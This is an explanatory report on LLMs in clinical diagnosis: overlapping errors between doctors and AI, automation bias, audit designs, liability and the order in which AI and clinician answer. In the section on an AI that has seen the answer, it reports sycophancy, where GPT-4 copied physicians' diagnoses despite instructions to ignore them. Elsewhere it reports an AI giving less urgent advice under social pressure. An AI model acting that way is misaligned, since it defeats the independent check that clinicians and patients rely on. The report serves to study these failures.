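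Examination data suggest that the questions that are hard for LLMs only partly overlap with those that are hard for people. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had 13 open models answer questions from two American licensing examinations, one for doctors and one for physician assistants, and compared the results with how hard human candidates had found each question. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between a model's being wrong and human difficulty was at most about 0.27. The probability that a model gave to the correct option is a finer measure of difficulty than whether its answer was right, and it did somewhat better, at up to 0.33 for the doctors' examination and 0.39 for the other. The people were examination candidates, not practising doctors, and the models were not the strongest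 available.

### Cases that doctors and LLMs both miss

A direct answer requires doctors and LLMs to work on the same cases. The largest such comparison is by Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis, along with 40,762 answers that physicians had already given there. They then asked five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. A physician or LLM missed a case if the correct diagnosis was not on their list.

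The LLMs missed between 34% and 54% of the cases. Individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that an LLM had missed, and usually ranked it first. Physicians, in turn, missed 49% of the cases, and the LLMs named the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of those. Zöller and colleagues concluded that physicians and LLMs make different kinds of errors, and groups that combined the two did better than groups of either alone.

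The same percentages also show that the errors are not independent. Physicians caught 30% to 38% of the cases an LLM missed, so they missed 62% to 70% of them, compared with 49% of all cases. For the best LLM, the LLM and the physician both missed about 24% of cases, whereas independent errors would have given 17%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.3. A physician still helps the best LLM considerably, reducing the share of cases that nobody gets right from 34% to 24%, but this is only about 60% of the reduction that independent errors would have given.

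A more accurate group of doctors still misses many of the same cases as an LLM. When Zöller and colleagues combined the answers of five physicians, the group missed only 22% of the cases, but the LLMs solved just 17% to 32% of those. The group and the best LLM missed about 15% of all cases in common, twice the share expected if their errors were independent. This would be expected if combining answers removes the easier mistakes first and leaves mostly the cases that are hard for everyone.

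When a diagnosis and its check are both wrong, the error is easier to detect if the two answers differ, because the disagreement shows that something is wrong and a third person can look again. If the answers match, the check seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis. When both were wrong, two LLMs were more likely to agree on the same wrong diagnosis than a physician and an LLM were, which is a problem for any plan to have one AI system check another.

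These results probably overstate how often such errors happen in a clinic. The platform's editors choose cases for their teaching value, which may leave out many of the simple ones, and the physicians did worse than doctors generally do in practice. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the physicians, since they could submit just one diagnosis while the LLMs had to give five. The LLMs are old, and current ones miss much less.

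In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) compared eight doctors with five newer AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 150 invented primary care cases. The doctors and AI systems questioned simulated patients in Polish and then gave a diagnosis. Each case went to one or two of the doctors, who put the right diagnosis first 57% of the time, compared with 67% to 82% for the AI systems. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, one of the five systems.

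All five AI systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, every doctor who saw the case was wrong too. The doctors were wrong 43% of the time overall, so by chance we would expect this in at most three or four of the eight. The researchers' three-point rating of case complexity would not have identified this overlap. From the simplest level to the most complex, Doctorina was right in 84%, 79% and 80% of cases, while the doctors were right in 64%, 47% and 37%. Doctorina's errors therefore look nearly unrelated to difficulty as the researchers rated it. The rating didn't reflect whatever made the eight cases hard for everyone, although only 15 cases were at the top level, so the figures for that level are very uncertain.

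A smaller study of rare diseases had a similar result. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with senior and intermediate physicians on 40 cases, counting a group as right if more than half of its answers were. Before the doctors had any help, the LLM was right in 36 cases, including 13 that both groups of doctors got wrong. Both groups also got the remaining four wrong, so they would not have caught any of the LLM's errors, although the LLM could have caught many of theirs. Four errors are too few to support a general rule.

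When every reader gets a case wrong, the reference standard may also be at fault. *From Small to Large* (2026) put 3,076 medical questions to twelve models, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. The researchers had a newer LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the answer keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. An LLM's judgment isn't proof, and the researchers describe the questions as needing review. But a mistaken key can make two correct answers look like a shared error, so anyone who counts shared errors should have experts re-examine those cases before drawing conclusions from them.

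### An audit of shared errors

A hospital can't assume that its own doctors and its own AI tool will behave like those in a published study. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts an LLM. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer. The evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information, and score both answers against a reference standard that they chose in advance. Every case goes into one of four cells. To show how this works, Amoei and colleagues invented an audit of 1,000 cases:

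| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

In the 80 cases that only the clinician got wrong, the model's advice might correct the error. In the 60 that only the model got wrong, a clinician who trusts it too much could replace a good decision with a bad one. The 15 cases (1.5%) that both got wrong are the shared errors. The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of all cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%, or about seven cases. The observed figure is 2.1 times that.

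Although the ratio is 2.1, the correlation between the errors is only about 0.10. The two measures can diverge widely because the ratio depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Pair of readers | Error rates | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician and the best LLM, Zöller and colleagues | 49% and 34% | 17% | 24% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Five physicians and the best LLM, Zöller and colleagues | 22% and 34% | 7% | 15% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
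| Invented audit, Amoei and colleagues | 9.5% and 7.5% | 0.71% | 1.5% | 2.1 | 0.10 |

A reader who is wrong half the time would, by chance alone, be wrong on half the cases the first check gets wrong, so their shared errors can't be much more than twice the chance rate. When errors are rare, even a weak tendency to fail together can double the number of shared errors. The same results could therefore sound negligible when a vendor truthfully reports a correlation of 0.10 and alarming when a critic reports twice as many shared errors as expected.

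Amoei and colleagues want the hospital to set its limits before the audit begins. The model has to be accurate enough and share few errors with the clinicians, the harm from its own errors has to be manageable, and the clinicians have to keep their independent judgement. For example, they suggest rejecting a model if its shared error rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if the model and clinicians made errors independently, which gives a limit of about 0.86% in the invented audit. The model fails because the entire 95% confidence interval for its shared error rate, 0.9% to 2.5%, is above that limit. They recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

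If the interval includes the limit, the audit was too small to be conclusive, and the hospital must either examine more cases or restrict how it uses the tool. This will happen very often. At the error rates in the example, a pair of readers whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because they make about seven shared errors on average and the whole interval lies below the limit only if there are two or fewer. Even with 20,000 cases, they would pass only 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues used 29 physicians to establish a reference standard for 100 cases, so very few hospitals could establish one for 20,000.

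A limit based on the ratio can also favour the wrong model. If the model in the example were replaced with one that is wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the clinician, the ratio would fall to the ideal value of 1.0. But shared errors would rise from 15 to 19, and the model would make many more errors of its own. The proposal therefore also sets a limit on accuracy. Mistakes in the reference standard also matter, because eight wrong reference answers among the 1,000 cases could account for nearly all of the excess in the example.

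Amoei and colleagues call their framework conceptual and have not tried it in a hospital. As far as they know, nobody has published such a four-cell table for an LLM and unaided clinicians on a hospital's own cases. An audit's result would apply only to the model version tested, so the hospital would need a new audit after a vendor's update. The result would also describe only how the model and clinicians perform separately. Clinicians who see the model's answer may simply adopt it, so the proposal includes repeating the audit with clinicians using the tool.

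An audit of 1,000 cases could still be used to estimate how often the model is right when the clinicians are wrong. In the invented audit, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong, or 84% (95% confidence interval roughly 76% to 90%). If its errors were independent of theirs, the figure would be 92.5%. The model shares about twice as many errors with the clinicians as chance predicts, but it is still right in most of the cases they get wrong.

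## When a clinician checks the AI's advice

The default safeguard for clinical AI is a clinician who reads the advice and can reject it. This needs no new staff or software, and regulators in North America and Europe rely on it. In the audit that Amoei and colleagues invented, clinicians working alone gave the right answer in 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong, which suggests they would be good at checking its advice. But clinicians have to read the advice to check it, and reading it may change the answer they would have reached alone.

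To stop harmful advice, a clinician has to notice that something is wrong, have the knowledge and time to find the right answer, and act against the advice. The chance of stopping it is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose clinicians notice half of the 200 harmful answers in the example of 10,000 consultations, find the right answer in 80% of the cases they notice, and act on it in 90% of those. They stop 72 harmful answers (200 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) and let 128 through, even though they do fairly well at the last two steps.

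### Noticing a rare error

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can lead to both kinds of error. In the infected heart valve case, the resident might start the steroid because the model recommended it, and might also forget the blood cultures because the model didn't mention them.

The habit is partly a reasonable response to experience. The average active OpenEvidence user sends about 40 queries a month. If 2% of the answers were harmful, that user would get a harmful one every five or six weeks, with dozens of sound answers in between. At 0.5%, the user would get one every five months. A user who stopped checking would save time every day and seldom see a bad result.

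Psychologists have studied this sort of watching since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

People also miss a larger share of whatever they seldom find, even when they are not tired, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures, similar to X-rays of luggage, for a tool. When half of the pictures contained one, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools, and when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in radiologists reading mammograms. They missed 12% of the cancers in a set where half of the cases had cancer, but 30% when the cases appeared among their ordinary screening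 work. People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner and to require stronger evidence before they raise an alarm.

Reading a page of advice is a different task from searching a picture, so the size of the effect could differ, but there are reasons to expect it to be no smaller. When errors are scattered and the prose is equally confident throughout, a clinician has no cue to be careful. Wu and colleagues also point out that when the error is an omission, the incomplete answer looks just like a complete one to a reader who trusts it.

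*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes the one study that directly measured how often clinicians notice AI errors. The study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, asked junior clinicians to find hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up, in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and about 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher. At that rate, a clinician would catch about 32 of the 200 harmful answers. However, the encounters were simulated, the clinicians were inexperienced, and many made-up details would not harm a patient.

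### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of what happens when physicians receive bad advice from an LLM. They published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary references and, if they wished, GPT-4o's recommendation for each case. Half were offered the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

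Three physicians scored the diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given sound advice had the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

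These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors didn't affect performance in those cases, the whole drop came from the other three, where it was twice the average, at about 28 points for the score and 37 for the diagnosis. Even so, the physicians would have put the right diagnosis first in more than half of the flawed cases. The check worked some of the time, although some of those physicians may have been right only because they never opened the advice.

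Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. The design supports their reading, because both groups had access to the same source and differed only in whether its advice was right. A misprinted textbook or a mistaken senior colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. To isolate a bias towards machines, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong advice and tell one of them that a colleague wrote it. A group with no advice would also help, because some of the 14-point difference may have come from good advice raising the control group's scores rather than bad advice lowering the other group's.

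A hospital choosing a remedy needs to know whether physicians trust LLMs in particular or any confident source. If they tend to believe any confident source, a course on the peculiarities of LLMs addresses the wrong problem. Ashoo takes the trial as evidence that AI training made no difference, but every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make physicians' checks of AI advice reliable. The team that ran the trial has since tried a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

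The trial may also overstate how well physicians catch the AI's errors. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained an error, so a physician who caught one had reason to distrust the rest. Errors are far rarer in a clinic, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that physicians would miss a larger share of them there.

### Knowing enough, and having the time

A clinician who becomes suspicious still has to find out what is right. Ashoo, an emergency physician's newsletter on AI in medicine, divides this work into three steps. The clinician first checks that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, then that the model has interpreted them properly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient.

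In the steroid example, the resident can open the cited paper and confirm within a minute that it recommends steroids for the inflammatory disease. The resident needs longer to discover that the researchers had excluded anyone with a possible infection. To see that this patient might have one, the resident has to go back to the history and examination and work through the diagnosis again. By then the resident has done most of the work that the AI was supposed to save, and Ashoo asks why anyone would use the tool if checking it takes that much work.

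Clinicians are also likely to know least about the topics on which they ask for advice. Surgeons, for example, mostly ask OpenEvidence about non-surgical topics. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which reproduces the summary of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, reports that junior clinicians gain more from AI than senior ones. That helps average performance, but junior clinicians are also the least equipped to notice when the advice is wrong. Regular use could make this worse. In its summary of recent literature, epocrates warns that using AI may erode the skills needed to supervise it.

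AI assistance does not seem to free much time for checking. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median time per case was 519 seconds with the model and 565 without, a difference that chance could explain. Even with the model, the median was nearly nine minutes, which is most of a ten-minute appointment, and these physicians had no patient in the room.

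*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, timed physicians checking documents rather than diagnoses. Seventeen physicians completed the trial, writing discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those who edited an LLM's draft took about a minute less per summary than those who wrote from scratch, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes less to half a minute more, and they took longer on the referrals. If clinicians have to save time with a tool to justify its price, the obvious way is to spend less time checking its output.

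### Good advice that physicians leave out

Clinicians can also accept too little of the AI's advice, and the physician study that accompanies NOHARM suggests that this is at least as common as accepting too much.

Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalist physicians six NOHARM cases each. For two cases, the physicians could use only conventional references. For another two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use anything they liked, including commercial medical AI tools. The physicians wrote a plan for each case, and the researchers scored it on the same scale as the AI systems' plans. Plans score higher when they include the right actions and leave out the wrong ones, with more weight for actions that could prevent or cause severe harm.

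The physicians did better when they could use AI, but the gain was modest, and they still scored below the leading LLMs working alone. Many hardly used the tool. Seventy-two of the 101 sent it at least one message, and in the 222 cases where they did, they averaged 1.8 messages. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate suggestions that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added all of the model's suggestions, including the bad ones, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model.

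That result supports blind acceptance less than it seems to. The expert ratings cover medical harm to the patient but not cost, so even many extra tests barely lower a plan's rating. As with the models' omissions, some of the missing items were probably routine counselling and follow-up. Physicians who chose to use AI may also differ from those who didn't, so only the comparison between the assigned conditions shows the effect of access to AI. Still, access did help, and the physicians left much of the AI's help unused.

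Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow a program's advice. According to epocrates, it appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise. Goh and colleagues may have seen some of it in 2023, when physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without access and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the model.

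Over-reliance and under-use pull against each other, because telling clinicians to be more suspicious makes them reject more good advice as well as more bad. The invented audit by Amoei and colleagues can put both failures on one scale. Of its 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Everything depends on what the clinician does in the 140 cases where exactly one of them is right:

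| What the clinician does in those 140 cases | Wrong final decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 95 |
| Always takes the model's answer | 75 |
| Flips a coin | 85 |
| Accepts half of the good corrections and a tenth of the bad | 61 |
| Accepts 80% of the good corrections and half of the bad | 61 |
| Always picks the right answer | 15 |

The sceptical clinician in the fourth row and the trusting one in the fifth end up with the same number of errors. Both do better than the model alone because they can, to some degree, tell good advice from bad. A clinician who can't do this gets a result between 75 and 95 however much they trust the model, and would do best to always follow it.

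### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Trials usually compare clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't. This is a weak test of how well clinicians check the AI, because clinicians using AI can do better than those without it and still do worse than the AI alone. A better test compares the clinician and AI together with whichever of them does better alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for such evidence up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. In these, clinicians with an LLM were right an estimated 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the LLM improved or worsened accuracy. Scores that combined diagnosis and management, also pooled from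 two studies, rose by 4.9 points on average, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranges from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using the AI did not always outperform it.

The evidence is firmer outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in any field. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between individual scores. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. However, their 2024 analysis, which they did themselves on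 mostly older kinds of AI, gave similar results, at 0.64 better and 0.23 worse.

Recent clinical work fits this pattern or is too small to contradict it. An analysis of 52 studies, reproduced by HIFA, shows that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI rarely combine their strengths fully. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI had 1.24 times the odds of success of the AI alone, but the interval, from 0.45 to 3.44, is so wide that either could be much better.

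An article in Medical Economics concludes from the 2024 analysis that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. This is a fair description of average scores in experiments, but it goes too far as advice to remove the physician. A physician who makes many routine answers slightly worse but stops a rare lethal one would lower the average score and still be worth having. Written cases also include facts that someone had to collect, such as the heart murmur, which no model would have heard.

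Few studies have measured whether patients do better when a clinician checks an AI's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. Many discussed patient safety and accountability, but few tested either.

### A better AI and a weaker check

Wu and colleagues warn that more capable systems can paradoxically raise the risk, because clinicians trust them more and catch fewer of their errors. Whether patients end up worse off depends on which changes faster, the number of errors or the share that clinicians miss. Suppose that an AI system gives 200 harmful answers in 10,000 consultations and that clinicians miss 40% of them. A new version gives only 50, but the clinicians have relaxed and now miss 80%:

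| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 50 |
| Share that clinicians miss | 40% | 80% |
| Harmful answers that clinicians catch | 120 | 10 |
| Harmful answers that reach patients | 80 | 40 |
| Answers read for each one caught | 83 | 1,000 |

The check has become much weaker, but half as many patients come to harm. An investigator who looked only at the 40 remaining cases would find that clinicians had accepted most of the errors, and might blame the new version for making them careless, even though patients are better off with it.

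This doesn't hold for every improvement. If the new version gave 150 harmful answers and clinicians missed 80% of them, 120 would reach patients instead of 80. The share that clinicians miss can rise from the original 40% to at most 100%, so a version with fewer than 80 harmful answers would leave patients safer even if nobody checked anything. A smaller improvement could leave them worse off if it made the AI seem much better than it is.

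The total also depends on how often clinicians use the tool. If they consulted the new version twice as often, 80 harmful answers would again reach patients, though spread over 20,000 consultations. If they began asking it harder questions, the error rate would rise.

The last row of the table concerns the time spent checking. If a clinician spends one minute on each answer, checking 10,000 answers takes 167 hours with either version. Clinicians catch one harmful answer for every hour and 23 minutes of checking with the old version, compared with one for every 17 hours or so with the new one. A hospital could reasonably ask whether that time would protect more patients if spent elsewhere.

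### What the law asks of the clinician

According to Ashoo, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American physicians, stated in 2024 that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. European law puts more of the duty on the hospital. Most clinical AI tools count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that hospitals using them must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of it.

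Hospitals had expected to meet these duties by August 2026, and only 26% of the hospital representatives in one EU study felt ready. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The European duty matches the steps of the check fairly well, since competence and training help clinicians verify advice and authority lets them reject it. But it covers who oversees the AI and sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. American rules have a similar gap. To stay outside the FDA's device regulation, software that gives written advice has to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but a developer can meet this condition by showing sources and reasoning, whether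 or not anyone reads them. The condition also helps least with omissions. Even if the basis for recommending a steroid is clear, a clinician can review all of it without learning that the patient needs blood cultures.

Courts may discourage clinicians from acting against an AI's advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the problem than when it had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors found against the radiologist over the bleed and 78.7% over the cancer. Fewer did so when they were told the AI's error rate.

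In these cases the AI was right, so the jurors had some reason to count its warning against the radiologist. But radiologists don't know in advance which warnings are right. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, fears that they will order unneeded scans to protect themselves. The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and to make the companies carry adequate insurance. Shielding clinicians might make them more willing to overrule the AI, but it would also remove one of their reasons to check it.

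### Changing who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether how responsibility is assigned changes what physicians do. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination. For each case, the physician gave a first diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's answer and reasoning, and could then change the diagnosis if it differed from the AI's.

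The groups differed only in what the screen told them about responsibility. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that physician and AI developers shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic" group, reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such arrangement. Besides accuracy, Liu and Wu measured the gap between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, on a scale where 0 is ideal:

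| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility, which is roughly the American medical boards' policy, made no detectable difference. Equal sharing left physicians much too confident, and their accuracy dropped, though possibly by chance. The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

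It is less clear that the reminder made the physicians better at catching the AI's errors. Those who got it agreed with the AI more often than the control group and changed their diagnoses more often. Some of the gain may therefore come from accepting good advice they would otherwise have ignored, and the accuracy score doesn't separate this from catching errors. The study also needs repeating, because it had 24 physicians in each group and involved no real patients or consequences. Liu and Wu add that clinicians may stop paying attention to the reminder once they have seen it many times.

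A more basic limit is that the reminder appeared only when the physician and the AI disagreed. When the physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's, the program went straight to the next case. If both had made the same mistake, nothing on the screen gave the physician a reason to look again.

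## Who answers first: AI before, after or alongside the clinician

The physicians in Liu and Wu's study had to give a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. A hospital could instead show them the AI's answer first, collect the two answers separately, or have the AI respond only when it finds a problem. The choice affects whether either answer can influence the other, and therefore how a wrong AI answer might reach the patient.

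### One wrong answer in four orders

In the earlier example of the patient with the infected heart valve, suppose the resident, working alone, would have suspected an infection and ordered blood cultures. The AI wrongly favours a diagnosis of inflammatory disease and recommends a steroid.

If the AI answers first, the resident reads about the inflammatory disease before considering anything else. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, also favors the AI's answer. The resident may never think of an infection, so a single mistake, accepting the advice, is enough to put the patient on a steroid.

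If the clinician answers first, the resident writes "possible heart infection, take cultures" before seeing the AI's advice. The resident would then have to abandon a written plan to follow conflicting advice. This order gives much less protection when the resident has made the same mistake as the AI, because the AI's agreement then looks like confirmation.

In the third order, the AI and the clinician answer separately, and software or a colleague compares the results. The conflict between the steroid and the cultures is then obvious. The wrong answer reaches the patient only if whoever settles the conflict chooses it, or if the resident made the same mistake and there was no conflict. This order also takes the most work, since the clinician has to work through every case in full and someone has to resolve the disagreements.

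The fourth order is the safety-net design, in which the AI reads the clinician's decision and stays silent unless it detects a possible error. If the AI wrongly favours a steroid, it may warn the resident that the plan lacks one, and the resident may give in. If the resident also favours the steroid, the AI says nothing. The patient is then no worse off than without the AI, unless the resident was less careful because the AI was checking the plan.

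An AI that stays silent when it is unsure also withholds good advice. In the invented audit by Amoei and colleagues, clinicians who see all of the model's answers accept 80% of its 80 good corrections and half of its 60 bad ones. Their errors fall from 95 to 61, 30 of which come from accepting bad corrections. Suppose the AI instead shows its answer only when it is fairly sure, so that half of the good corrections get through but only a fifth of the bad ones. The same clinicians then accept 32 good corrections and 6 bad ones, which leaves 69 errors (95 − 32 + 6). The AI interrupts them 52 times instead of 140 and causes 6 errors instead of 30, but the total is higher because it prevents only 32 errors instead of 64.

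### A trial of two orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the first two orders. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with long instructions. In one group, 27 physicians read the AI's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before writing their own. In the other, 43 physicians wrote their answers first, pasted them into the AI with the case, and could then revise them. The AI was also supposed to list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

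Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the part of the score that covers the final diagnosis and next steps.

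The 75% comes from the answers the second group gave before seeing the AI. Nobody reconsidered a case without the AI's help, so some of that group's gain may come from thinking about the case again. After the second group saw the AI, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

The AI's advice was mostly good, so any order that made physicians follow it more closely would have raised their scores. The same order could do the most damage when the advice is bad, so these results don't establish that hospitals should let the AI go first. To test that, researchers would have to plant errors in the advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, and then compare the orders.

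### An AI that has seen the answer

The two groups also differed in how much the AI's answers resembled the physician's. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group, using the same written cases in both samples. When the AI answered second, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29). When it answered first, this happened in 3% (1 of 29), even though those physicians could read the AI's list before writing their own. For the suggested next steps, the figures were 52% when the AI answered second and 24% when it answered first.

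The instructions had told the AI to disregard what the physician had written. But an LLM generates its answer from all the text in its prompt, including any part it is told to ignore. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

An AI that has seen the clinician's answer is therefore no longer an independent reader. Suppose that in the 10,000 consultations the clinician is wrong in 1,000 and the AI, if it can't see the clinician's answer, is wrong in 200, with independent errors. Now let the AI see the answer and simply copy it half of the time:

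| | AI can't see the clinician's answer | AI copies it in half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,820 | 8,910 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 980 | 490 |
| Only the AI wrong | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 510 |

The AI's answer now conflicts with only half as many of the clinician's errors. The two also agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. If two wrong answers always match, a shared answer is wrong about one time in 440 in the first column and one time in 18 in the second.

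The remedy is for the AI and the clinician to answer without seeing each other's work. The software sends the AI the history, examination and test results, saves its reply before it can receive any of the clinician's conclusions, and then puts the two answers side by side. Either the AI or the clinician can finish first. This prevents copying, but hard cases will still mislead both, so some shared errors will remain.

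It is also difficult to hide every opinion from the AI. The clinician chooses which facts to record and how to word them, and a note that calls a pain "mild" already contains a judgement. The notes can also include other people's opinions. TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health shifted towards less urgent advice when patients' friends or relatives played down the symptoms.

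A safety net can't judge the clinician's plan without reading it, and reading it could influence the AI's own diagnosis. To avoid this, the AI could write its diagnosis from the facts before it sees the plan. The best-studied safety net, a Kenyan system called AI Consult, instead reads the clinician's notes and decisions together.

### AI Consult before it became a safety net

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most of the patients and work largely without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its electronic record that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returned written advice. This first version of AI Consult gave a second opinion only when clinicians asked for it.

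Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) audited this version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Clinicians had used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024, and a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of the records. Almost all the advice agreed with local guidelines. Invented or plainly inaccurate statements appeared in 3.4% of answers, and abbreviations caused many of them. For example, a clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model read it as "female genital circumcision".

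The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), most often an inappropriate medicine. Of these, 67 appeared in the final record, 25 in full and 42 in part. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result. The advice also led clinicians to remove or reduce the danger in 118 of the 547 records that contained a safety concern before the AI consultation.

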